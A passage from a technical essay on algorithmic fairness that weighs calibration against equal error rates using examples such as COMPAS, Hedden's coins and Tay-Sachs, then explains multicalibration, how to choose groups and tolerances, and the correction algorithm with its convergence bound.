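The example is only illustrative because it has just two scores and counts all errors equally. Hardt and colleagues studied a more realistic case, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a lender that profits from loans to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2%, and approving the same share of each racial group 69.8%. With the single cutoff, among people who would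 not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people. Equalized odds reduced profit because it prevented the lender from predicting defaults in any group more accurately than in the group for which the scores worked worst.

### The case for following the evidence

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that unequal error rates need not be a sign of discrimination. In their example, a forecaster predicts the weather in two cities for ten winter days, a year ahead. The forecaster gives every day an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in the other. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are calibrated. The mayor of the rainy city complains that its sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's but were given a much higher chance of rain.

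The complaint is true, but the forecaster could have given sunny days the same average forecast in both cities only by misreporting the evidence. People knew which city was wetter, but they couldn't tell in advance which of its days would be dry.

Their second example is Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is rare in the general population but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A genomics company that lowered its risk estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalise error rates would mislead the people most in need of a warning. It also shouldn't give every Ashkenazi customer the same estimate. Multicalibration would require the company to look for further differences within both populations, even if this led to a higher false positive rate among Ashkenazi customers.

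*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues for a more general conclusion. In its example, everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random to room A or room B. A predictor uses the label on each person's coin as that person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict.

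| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
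| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

This predictor satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists from the literature, calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. The error rates differ because most people in room A have clearly biased coins, whereas everyone in room B is close to the cutoff. Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions could all hold here, but one way to meet them would be to ignore the labels and give everyone a score of 0.5.

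A gap in error rates does not by itself prove unfairness. Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that if a score of 0.7 corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, anyone relying on it would in effect treat people differently because of their group.

People are not assigned to racial groups at random, and Hedden acknowledges that race affects the features people have and how others treat them. But one fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. Some philosophers have also objected that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance, while real predictions about people are based on what happened to others. Fleisher replies in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that the example would be no less fair if the labels were based on past flips of other coins from the same factory run.

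Calibration can also conflict with the idea that a predictor should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. A calibrated predictor then has to take into account which room a coin is in. Hedden would rather let predictors use group membership than give up calibration, but many discrimination laws do not permit that use.

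### Why error rates still matter

Unlike a weather forecast, a risk score can send the person it describes to jail. When a flag means detention, the false positive rate in a group is the share of its members with outcome 0 who are detained. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that the people with outcome 0 in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

Chouldechova works out what this means for sentencing. If people with high-risk scores receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the difference in average penalty between the non-reoffenders in two groups is

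$$(t_{\max} - t_{\min})(\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_2).$$

With penalties of 0 and 12 months, non-reoffenders in the worked example would serve an average of 2.4 months in group A and about 0.7 months in group B. Reoffenders would serve an average of 9.6 months in A and 6 in B. Both reoffenders and non-reoffenders therefore receive a heavier average penalty in the group with the higher base rate.

Longer criminal records do not fully explain the COMPAS gap. Chouldechova finds that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high-risk score that White defendants had. After adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, they still had 1.72 times the odds. The burden of mistaken high-risk scores therefore fell more heavily on Black defendants than on White defendants with similar records. The scores could still be calibrated,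 because base rates can differ among people with similar records too.

A defender of calibration can correctly answer that nobody knew which of the people scoring 0.8 would turn out to be harmless. Hardt and colleagues argue that the burden of that uncertainty should fall on the decision maker, who can pay for better predictions, and not on the people whom the predictor classifies poorly. The university in the previous section took 50 applicants from the wealthy school and none from the poorer one, where all the files looked alike. Under equal opportunity, it could keep those 50, who include 90% of the wealthy school's eventual graduates, but it would also have to admit a random 90 of the poorer school's 100 applicants. Half of those 90 would not graduate on time, so the university would have a strong reason to introduce a placement test.

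Full equalized odds would be much harsher. Any rule for the poorer school has equal true and false positive rates, because the files there contain no useful information. The university would therefore have to admit applicants from the wealthy school by lottery too. Its errors in predicting who graduates would rise from 60 to 100 among the 200 applicants. The university would have an even stronger incentive to collect better data, but until it did, the lottery would turn away some able students at both schools.

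Another argument is about justice. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the view that discrimination is wrong when it compounds earlier injustice. If people look less creditworthy because somebody has already wronged them, a lender that relies on this harms them a second time. On this view, the lender may have a duty to discount such differences, even if doing so makes its predictions less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination". They concede that an advocate of equalized odds could answer "yes, and purposely so!" when accused of departing from the true probabilities.

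Hardt and colleagues show how equalized odds can have this effect. In one of their scenarios, a person's chance of repaying a loan depends only on wealth, and one group is richer than the other. The best score is wealth, $X_3$, but it violates equalized odds. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is $X_3 - A$, where $A$ is 1 for the richer group and −1 for the poorer one. This correction raises the scores of people in the poorer group.

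In another scenario, the best score is the sum of a financial record $X_2$ and the group variable $A$, and the same correction removes $A$, so that only the record remains. Most people would say this ends profiling. The outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no test that uses only these quantities can show whether the correction removes a prejudice or grants a preference.

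Equalized odds is also a poorly targeted way to compensate groups for injustice. The size of the adjustment depends on base rates and on how well the score predicts outcomes, not directly on how much injustice a group has suffered. Dwork and colleagues propose stating what outcomes would be in a fairer world, which at least makes the correction explicit.

Comparing error rates can also reveal that a predictor ignores differences between people within a group, which ordinary calibration allows. If the predictor in the worked example gave all 1,000 members of group B a score of 0.32, it would still be calibrated in both groups. But it would flag nobody in B and miss all 320 people with outcome 1, just as the mortgage lender missed the reliable borrowers in the poor community. A false negative rate of 100% in B and 20% in the other group would prompt somebody to investigate. Multicalibration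 also rules out the uniform score if the 200 people who should score 0.8 form a group in the collection. The false negative rate in B then returns to 50%, so the repaired predictor still does not satisfy equalized odds.

### Whether a score means the same for everyone

Hedden argues for calibration on the assumption that a calibrated score means the same thing for members of different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that people belong to many groups at once. In Hu's example, everyone in eight equally large groups has a risk score of 8 out of 10. The table gives the share of each group with the outcome.

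| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% |

The scores are calibrated by race, by age and by race and age together, since the average of each row is 80%. Emily, a White woman aged 20, has a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if we judge her as a White person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we judge her as a woman, and 70% if we judge her as a White woman aged 20. Philosophers call this dependence on the choice of group the reference class problem. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right group by which to judge her, and Hu finds no argument for that assumption in the literature.

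Adding sex to the collection of groups, along with its combinations with race and age, would force a multicalibrated predictor to change Emily's score to 0.7. Hu accepts that this can improve accuracy but denies that it solves the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group. Anyone who had a method for finding the right group for each person could look up the probability in that group directly and would not need calibration to interpret a score.

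Hu is right that calibration within a few groups does not determine what an individual score means. The argument is less damaging to multicalibration as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues present it, because they require calibration only in groups that somebody could have identified beforehand. A multicalibrated score of 0.7 supports the more modest claim that no group in the collection gives grounds for changing it. This is of some use to Emily, since a lender that knows her sex has no excuse for ignoring it if sex is in the collection and the law allows its use. The value of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on which groups somebody chose to include.

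The objection does not favor equal error rates, since Hu extends it to the other statistical criteria. False positive rates may be equal across racial groups but differ between men and women. Requiring equal error rates across many subgroups raises the same question of which subgroups count. Hu also warns against judging criteria by simplified cases such as Hedden's rooms, where the problem cannot arise because each person has one group and one relevant feature.

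### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher thinks that much of the dispute comes from treating these criteria as definitions of fairness. He collects examples of predictors that seem fair but violate a criterion, and others that seem unfair but satisfy one. Calibrated scores can also seem unfair. A bank could score loan applicants by postcode alone in order to exclude Black neighbourhoods. Its scores would still be calibrated by race if Black and White people within each postcode defaulted at the same rate.

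Fleisher, by contrast, describes a case in which a score violates calibration but nobody has reason to complain. A city wants to remove lead paint from houses. Treatment is cheap and lead poisoning in a child is terrible, so the city gives every house the top score of 10 and treats them all. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group.

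The lead-paint example is less convincing than the postcode one. Giving every house a score of 10 amounts to deciding to treat every house. The city could instead estimate each house's risk accurately and treat any house above a very low cutoff. This would have the same result without violating calibration. In Fleisher's affirmative action example, a university deliberately gives Black applicants higher scores than their chances of graduating would justify. Similarly, the university could use different cutoffs instead. These examples show that fair decisions need not follow calibrated scores mechanically, but they are weaker evidence that a predictor should be miscalibrated.

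Fleisher proposes that meeting or violating a criterion is evidence about fairness, and that the strength of that evidence depends on what else people know. Similarly, fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, although an innocent person can leave them and a murderer can wear gloves. Someone assessing a system should first consider which moral principles apply and what is known about the setting, then ask what results a fair system would produce and compare them with the actual results.

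For COMPAS, Fleisher judges that the unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence about fairness than the calibrated scores, because the question is who goes to jail needlessly. He thinks the higher rearrest rate among Black defendants is itself a product of injustice, through unequal economic opportunities, biased arrests or both. For a credit score that people use to judge whether they can afford a loan, he would expect a fair system to be calibrated. If repayment rates differ between groups, he would also expect unequal false positive rates, so they would not be evidence of unfairness. Hedden makes a similar point about gaps in error rates, as do Hardt and colleagues, though Hedden does not extend it to calibration.

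On this view, changing an error rate does not necessarily remove the unfairness it indicated. For example, giving more White defendants high COMPAS scores could equalise the false positive rates, but it would do nothing for the Black defendants in jail. Fleisher compares this to avoiding danger by sticking your head in the sand.

### Which facts about a use favour each criterion

The case for calibration is strongest when people need a reliable risk estimate and act on it for the benefit of the person scored, such as when a patient is considering a test for Tay-Sachs or a borrower is deciding how much debt to take on. The case is also strong when different people will use the same score for different purposes, because the builder cannot equalize error rates before users choose their cutoffs.

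Error rates matter more when a flag imposes a serious harm on one person to protect others, as pretrial detention does. The same gap in error rates between groups can be harmless if the flag brings a benefit. Fleisher cites an example in which a city offers free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Among defendants who would never have been violent, more men than women get a voucher, and few people would object.

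The reason the base rates differ also matters. A genetic difference in the risk of disease gives no reason to adjust the scores, whereas a difference that comes from past discrimination may justify a correction. If the difference comes from faulty records, neither criterion is reliable, because both use the recorded outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that many legal frameworks instead compare the share of each group that gets a favourable decision, which doesn't require recorded outcomes. They show that when base rates differ, a rule can satisfy both that test and equalized odds only by deciding at random.

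Equalising error rates makes more sense when the decision maker can do it by predicting better, as the university can with a placement test. A forecaster who has already used all the available information about next winter's weather can equalise error rates only by making the forecasts worse.

A builder can sometimes keep the scores calibrated and adjust the decisions to correct for disadvantage. Hardt and colleagues prove that the most accurate rule with equal error rates can always be built from the best unconstrained score and group membership. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest applying such a correction to a multicalibrated predictor, and Hedden mentions separate cutoffs for each group as a possible response to injustice. The scores then remain usable for other purposes, and anyone can see how large the correction is. But applying the rule requires knowing each person's group, which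 the law may forbid, and people with the same score can receive different decisions. A court that equalised the error rates of COMPAS in this way would have to release some Black defendants while detaining White defendants with identical scores.

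## Choosing the groups and how strict the requirement is

A builder who settles on calibrated scores still has to choose which groups the scores must be calibrated for and how much error to allow. The builder can meet a weak version of the requirement and still treat many people badly, as the mortgage lender did when it gave a whole community the same score.

### Averages, scores and bins

Let $f(x)$ be the score of a person with features $x$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define two requirements for a group collection $\mathcal{C}$. The weaker one, which later papers call multiaccuracy, compares only averages. For every group $S$ in the collection, the average score must be within a tolerance $\alpha$ of the average true probability:

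$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)-p^*(x)\mid x\in S]\,\bigr|\le\alpha.$$

Multicalibration requires that, for each score $v$, the average true probability among the members of $S$ with that score is within $\alpha$ of $v$. In a large enough set of people, the share with outcome 1 is close to the average true probability, so outcomes can be used to estimate it.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a true probability of 0.5, and a predictor gives a random half of them a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The average score is 0.5, which is right for the whole group and about right for any large subgroup chosen beforehand, so multiaccuracy allows this predictor. But half of the people at each score have outcome 1, so every score is wrong by 0.4, which multicalibration does not allow. A lender with a cutoff of 0.5 would refuse the 500 people who scored 0.1, even though their true probability is the same as everyone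 else's.

Many predictors give nearly every person a different score, and nobody can tell from a single outcome whether a score was right. The builder therefore divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of people in it who have outcome 1. Some bins will contain very few members of a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues skip any bin that contains less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of the group, where $\lambda$ is the bin width. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, the cutoff is 1% of the group, so at most 10% of the group goes unchecked across the ten bins. Narrower bins allow finer distinctions between people but require more data.

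Each group must also make up at least a minimum share of the population, written $\gamma$. If the builder has outcomes for 100,000 people and sets $\gamma$ at 1%, the smallest group may have 1,000 people and its smallest checked bin only 10. Ten people are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.5 from a rate of 0.6, so a builder who wants a tolerance of 0.1 needs more data or larger groups.

Some later definitions multiply a group's error by its share of the population, as Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) do in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*. A tolerance of 0.01 then allows the average score to be off by 0.2 in a group that makes up 5% of the population. Two predictors with the same reported multicalibration error can therefore have very different errors in small groups.

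### What single attributes hide

A clinic has 4,000 patients, with 1,000 in each combination of sex and age group. The table gives the share who have a disease.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Women | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the collection contains only men, women, younger patients and older patients, a score of 0.4 for everyone can be perfectly calibrated in all four groups and still be off by 0.2 in every combination of sex and age. This happens, for example, if each combination has 1,000 patients, and the case rate is 60% among older men and younger women but 20% among younger men and older women. A clinic that screens patients with scores above 0.5 would screen nobody. With accurate scores, it would screen the older men and younger women and find 1,200 of the 1,600 cases.

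Adding one more group to the collection, such as older men, is enough to correct this. The average score for older men then has to rise to 0.6. To keep the averages for men and for older patients at 0.4, the averages for younger men and older women must fall to 0.2, and the average for younger women must then rise to 0.6. With more attributes, or more values of each, the builder would have to add more groups.

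*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. In its example, race and gender are independent, and a rule accepts all Black men and White women, and no one else. The rule accepts half of all men, half of all women and half of each race, but no Black women.

The problem also occurs in real data, though less starkly. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit. They then corrected the scores either for race, ethnicity and gender separately or for combinations of them. The table gives the models' average calibration error in the combined groups, on visits not used to train them.

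| Groups used in the correction | Beth Israel Deaconess | Boston Children's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Each attribute separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Correcting for single attributes achieved half of the available improvement at one hospital and most of it at the other. The models' overall ability to separate admitted from discharged patients hardly changed. The remaining errors are several times larger than the 0.01 tolerance used in the correction. Part of this difference is probably noise, since calibration error is hard to measure in small groups, but a tolerance set during training clearly doesn't guarantee errors that small for new patients.

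### From a list of groups to every group a program can find

The simplest collection is a list of named groups. Futami and Ishida use 10 to 18 groups per dataset. For credit card default, they use 15 groups based on sex, education, marital status and age. People outside the project can read such a list and object to it, and the groups are usually large enough to check. However, the list protects only the groups its author thought of. A law or survey would not normally name the 200 people with steady work in the poor community as a group.

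A builder can instead make a group from every combination of certain attributes. This protects people such as the older men in the clinic, but the number of groups grows very quickly as attributes are added. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 combinations. The paper objects that nobody has given a clear reason for stopping at any particular level of detail. In practice, researchers stop after a few attributes. *Proportional Multicalibration*, a study of emergency admissions discussed below, uses at most three attributes and about 14 to 28 combinations, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes.

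The main problem with using more groups is that the groups get smaller. The number of groups is not in itself a serious statistical problem, because the amount of data needed grows only with its logarithm. Lett and colleagues ignore groups with less than 0.1% of visits, which at Boston Children's means fewer than about 22 visits. American Indian or Alaska Native children account for 28 visits there, so splitting them by gender leaves at least one of the two groups below the minimum. People in a group that small are protected only through the larger groups they also belong to.

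Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prefer a third approach, in which the collection contains every sufficiently large group that a bounded computation can define. For example, it could contain every such group that can be described with four attributes, or with a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes/no questions about a person's features. The questions can be about any feature, including job history and bank balance, so the collection can contain the people with steady work even if nobody thought of that group. The limit on computation excludes groups with no short description, such as a random set of people, for which it would make little sense to require calibration.

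This approach leaves out groups that are too small, too complicated to describe within the limit, or impossible to identify from the recorded features. In the clinic, trees with one question can define only men, women, younger patients and older patients, so the score of 0.4 would pass. Trees with two questions can define combinations of sex and age. Even then, a common method that builds trees by picking the single most informative question first could miss these combinations, because neither sex nor age is informative by itself. A builder who claims to have covered all small trees should explain how the search worked.

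Engineers often find it hard to name the groups. According to *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), they may not have decided which groups to protect, or may have to revise the definitions when laws and policies change. The paper's method needs only a list of features and uses decision trees to search for regions where the scores are wrong. Meta, where most of the team works, uses it in hundreds of models. The builder still has to choose the features, and the method can't use an unlisted feature to define a group.

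### Protected attributes and the law

The law may also restrict the choice of groups, as US fair lending law does by keeping race and gender out of risk models. A correction for women generally works only if the predictor can use each applicant's gender, so a lender under this rule can't simply add women to the collection of groups and apply the resulting correction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that singling out groups by sensitive attributes can be illegal in some contexts. They see an advantage in defining groups by computation, because the definitions need not refer to such attributes. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores are calibrated for women.

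To check a predictor, an auditor needs to know the protected attributes only for a sample of people with recorded outcomes, and the predictor does not need them as inputs. But auditors often lack this information, either because nobody collected it or because rules such as the US health privacy regulation restrict access to it.

Bharti and colleagues show what an auditor can still establish by guessing group membership from other features. Let $e$ be the share of people whom the guess misclassifies, and MSE the predictor's mean squared error. The multicalibration error for the true group is at most the error for the guessed group plus

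$$\min\left(e,\ \sqrt{\text{MSE}\cdot e}\right).$$

If the guess of group membership is wrong for 4% of people and the mean squared error is 0.16, this adds 0.04 to the bound. These errors are weighted by group size, so for a group with 10% of the population, 0.04 corresponds to an average error of up to 0.4 among its members. The bound is useful only when few people are misclassified compared with the size of the group. Even without data on protected attributes, a builder can correct a predictor for the guessed groups, and Bharti and colleagues prove that this can lower the bound.

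### Between groups and individuals

Rather than adding more groups, one could ask for fairness to each person directly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a decision rule should treat similar people similarly. They assume a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two people, which measures how much they differ in ways relevant to the task. If $M(x)$ gives the chances of each decision for person $x$, the rule must satisfy

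$$D\bigl(M(x),M(y)\bigr)\le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of chances. For a yes/no decision about a loan, two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may have chances of approval that differ by at most 10 percentage points.

This requirement is meant to stop abuses that group averages allow. For example, a firm could accept the same share of a minority as of everyone else but deliberately choose the minority's least suitable members. It is difficult to decide where the distances should come from. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose them or a civil rights organisation might propose them, and that they should be public and open to revision. A similar arrangement would suit the collection of groups, since whoever builds the predictor has some incentive to leave out groups for which it does badly.

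Multicalibration uses outcomes, so it doesn't need distances between people. It also rules out giving everybody the same score, which individual fairness permits. But it guarantees much less to any one person, because two people with the same true probability can receive different scores as long as the errors cancel out within every group in the collection. If the collection contained each person as a group of one, every score would have to equal that person's true probability, which nobody can learn from outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore describe multicalibration as a compromise between group and individual fairness.

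Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, apply the same compromise to distances between people. A panel of experts judges how similar the two people are in each of a random sample of pairs. Within every set of pairs in a collection, the predictions for the two people may differ, on average, by no more than the average distance plus a small tolerance. This can also protect many individuals. If the average distance in a set is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.01, the predictions differ by at most 0.02 on average, so at most a tenth of the pairs can have predictions that differ by 0.2 or more.

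Kearns and colleagues also want to protect many subgroups, but they compare decisions instead of scores. They study one requirement that the rule accept about the same share of every subgroup as of the whole population, and another that its false positive rate be about the same in each. For the acceptance rate, the gap between a subgroup and the whole population, multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population, must not exceed a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a subgroup with 10% of the population may differ by up to 10 percentage points, while a subgroup with 1% may differ by any amount. Like Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, they exclude groups defined after the fact, such as everyone the rule got wrong. They also prove that checking either requirement over a large collection of subgroups is as hard as a standard learning problem, and the same holds for achieving multicalibration.

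With accurate scores and a cutoff of 0.5, the clinic screens all the older men and younger women and nobody else. The scores satisfy multicalibration, but the decisions follow the same pattern as in the gerrymandering example and fail both of Kearns and colleagues' tests. In their example, however, outcomes don't depend on race or gender, so accurate scores would be the same for all four combinations and would give no reason to treat them differently. Multicalibration can distinguish the two cases because it takes outcomes into account.

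This is not always an advantage. The clinic's false positive rate is 100% in two of the combinations and zero in the others. If a flag meant detention instead of a test, the case for equal error rates would apply to these smaller groups as much as to large ones. But each extra group with its own base rate would mean giving up more to equalise the error rates.

### Looser and stricter versions

The builder can also change how strictly the scores are compared with outcomes. According to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025), the groups can be chosen independently of the calibration notion, so the versions of the requirement below can be used with any of the collections of groups above.

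Full multicalibration becomes expensive when there are more than two possible outcomes, for example when a hospital predicts which of ten diseases a patient has. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, propose a series of intermediate requirements for which it grows only polynomially. For yes/no outcomes, the requirement is

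$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,w(f(x))\,(y-f(x))]\,\bigr|\le\alpha,$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $c(x)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and $w$ is a weight that depends on the score. A constant weight gives multiaccuracy. Weights that pick out one bin at a time give full multicalibration. The intermediate requirements use powers of the score, and the next step after multiaccuracy, called degree 2, adds the weight $w(f)=f$.

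That one addition prevents overconfidence. If the degree-2 condition holds exactly, the average of $f\,p^*$ in each group equals the average of $f^2$. Then

$$0\le\mathbb{E}[c\,(f-p^*)^2]=\mathbb{E}[c\,p^{*2}]-\mathbb{E}[c\,f^2],$$

so the scores cannot be more spread out than the true probabilities. The random scores of 0.9 and 0.1 fail, because their average square is 0.41 and that of the true probabilities is 0.25.

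Degree 2 does not make every score reliable, though. Suppose a third of a group scores 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8, and the actual rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The errors cancel out in both the plain and the score-weighted average, so the predictor passes, but people who score 0.5 have a rate of only 0.3. Degree 2 is a sensible choice when there are many possible outcomes or little data. A builder whose users will act on a particular score, such as a cutoff of 0.5, should use full multicalibration if there is enough data.

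Swap multicalibration is stricter than the usual version. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) introduced it in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* to cover cases where different groups have errors at different scores. Suppose a predictor uses ten scores, each for a tenth of the population, and at each score a different group has a weighted error of 0.1 while the other groups have none. The usual version averages each group's errors over all the scores and then takes the largest average, which is 0.01. The swap version takes the largest group error at each score before averaging, which gives 0.1.

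The extra protection of swap multicalibration often requires nothing more, because the original multicalibration algorithm already searches for the worst group at each score. It can need more data if the builder uses methods designed to use as little data as possible. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that, with unlimited computing power and a complex collection of groups, swap multicalibration with a tolerance of 0.1 needs roughly ten times as much data as the usual version.

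Swap multicalibration error is easier to compute than the usual version when checking a finished predictor. With ten scores, the checker can look for the group with the largest error in each direction at each score, which takes 20 searches. The usual version requires finding a single group whose errors are large across all ten scores, whether upwards or downwards at each. Okoroafor's method for estimating that error tries every combination of directions, which takes 1,024 searches. This makes swap multicalibration attractive when a regulator or customer wants to test the predictor.

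A fixed tolerance is a problem for rare outcomes because it allows larger relative errors at low scores. With a tolerance of 0.05, people who score 0.9 have an actual rate of at least 0.85, so the score overstates their risk by at most about 6%. People who score 0.3 may have a rate of 0.25, an overstatement of 20%. If the score is 0.04, the actual rate can be anything from 0 to 0.09. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022), in *Proportional Multicalibration*, therefore require the error in each group and bin to be at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the actual rate there. Otherwise, they argue, a doctor could reasonably learn to distrust the scores of low-risk groups.

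They tested this on emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital that admitted 10% of Hispanic women and 42% of White men. The proportional correction hardly changed predictive performance, but compared with uncorrected models, it reduced the largest percentage error in any group and bin by 40% for logistic regression and 79% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

Ordinary multicalibration with a small enough tolerance achieves much of this improvement too. With the best settings for each method, the largest error for logistic regression was 33% of the actual rate after the ordinary correction and 29% after the proportional one. For the random forest, the figures were 36% and 33%. The proportional method needed far fewer updates to the scores (52 against 376 for logistic regression). Errors of about 30% are still large, however. The test also provides little evidence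 about truly rare outcomes, since the hospital admitted 31% of patients overall. When an outcome is very rare, even a few extra cases change the percentage error a great deal, and La Cava and colleagues' algorithm skips any group and bin where the actual rate is below a chosen minimum.

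## Training a predictor that meets the requirement

A builder who has chosen the groups and the tolerance can train a multicalibrated predictor by repeatedly correcting the scores that are wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues published an algorithm for this along with their definition of multicalibration.

### The correction algorithm

The algorithm can start from any predictor, even one that gives everyone a score of 1/2. With tolerance $\alpha$ and bins of width $\lambda$, it runs roughly as follows.

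```
start with any predictor f
repeat
    for each group S in the collection and each score bin v
        A = the members of S whose current score is in bin v
        if A contains at least a share αλ of S
            gap = average outcome in A − average score in A
            if the gap is larger than α in either direction
                add the gap to the score of everyone in A
                (keeping all scores between 0 and 1)
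until a full pass makes no change
give everyone in the same bin that bin's average score
```

The last line limits the number of different scores the predictor can give. Because this step can move a score by up to the width of a bin, the finished predictor has a tolerance of $\alpha+\lambda$ instead of $\alpha$.

In the clinic from the previous section, everyone starts with a score of 0.4, but the disease rate is 20% in two quarters of the patients (younger men and older women) and 60% in the other two. The collection contains men, women, patients under 50, patients 50 and over, and older men. If the clinic knows the averages exactly and the tolerance is below 0.2, four corrections are enough.

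| Correction | Whose scores change | New score | Mean squared distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older men | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Men who still score 0.4 (the younger men) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Patients under 50 who still score 0.4 (the younger women) | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Patients of 50 and over who still score 0.4 (the older women) | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column is the average of $(f-p^*)^2$ over all patients. It starts at 0.04 because every score is off by 0.2. Each correction removes that error for a quarter of the patients, which lowers the average by 0.01.

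The algorithm corrects younger women's scores even though they are not a group in the collection. After the second correction, they are the only patients under 50 who still have a score of 0.4. An algorithm for multiaccuracy would shift whole groups instead. After the first correction, the average score among men would be 0.5, so the algorithm would lower every man's score by 0.1, including the older men's scores, which the first correction had just corrected.

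### Why it always stops

The same measure of distance shows that the algorithm must stop. Let $A$ be a set that contains a share $\beta$ of the population, and let $\nu$ be the gap between its average true probability and its average score. Adding $\delta$ to every score in $A$ lowers the mean squared distance by

$$\beta\,(2\delta\nu-\delta^2)=\beta\,\bigl(\nu^2-(\nu-\delta)^2\bigr).$$

If the builder estimates the gap exactly, $\delta=\nu$ and the distance falls by $\beta\nu^2$. In the clinic this is $0.25\times0.2^2=0.01$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow the estimate to be off by up to $\alpha/4$ and make corrections only where the true gap is at least $\alpha/2$, so the distance still falls by at least $3\beta\alpha^2/16$. Keeping the scores between 0 and 1 never increases the distance, because the true probabilities lie in that range too.

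The distance can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. If every group contains at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, then every set that the algorithm corrects contains at least a share $\alpha\lambda\gamma$. The number of corrections is therefore at most on the order of $1/(\alpha^3\lambda\gamma)$. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ at 0.1, $\gamma$ at 1% and exact averages, each correction lowers the distance by at least one millionth. If everyone starts with a score of 1/2, the initial distance is at most 0.25, so the algorithm makes at most 250,000 corrections. This is a worst case; logistic regression needed only a few hundred updates in La Cava and colleagues' hospital test.

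This bound doesn't depend on the number of groups or the complexity of the true probabilities, so the algorithm stops within the same number of corrections even if those probabilities follow no pattern. The builder doesn't need to observe them either. Expected squared error against the outcomes equals the distance from $p^*$ plus a constant that reflects chance, so both fall by the same amount. In the clinic, squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

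The bound also limits how complicated the finished predictor can be. To score a new patient, a program takes the starting score and replays the corrections, applying each one only if the patient belongs to its group and their current score is in its bin. A multicalibrated predictor therefore never has to be much more complex than the groups, even if $p^*$ is. But in general it can't be simpler than the groups. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) prove this even for multiaccuracy in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, using a result from cryptography about how hard it is to fake a few bits of information about a secret.

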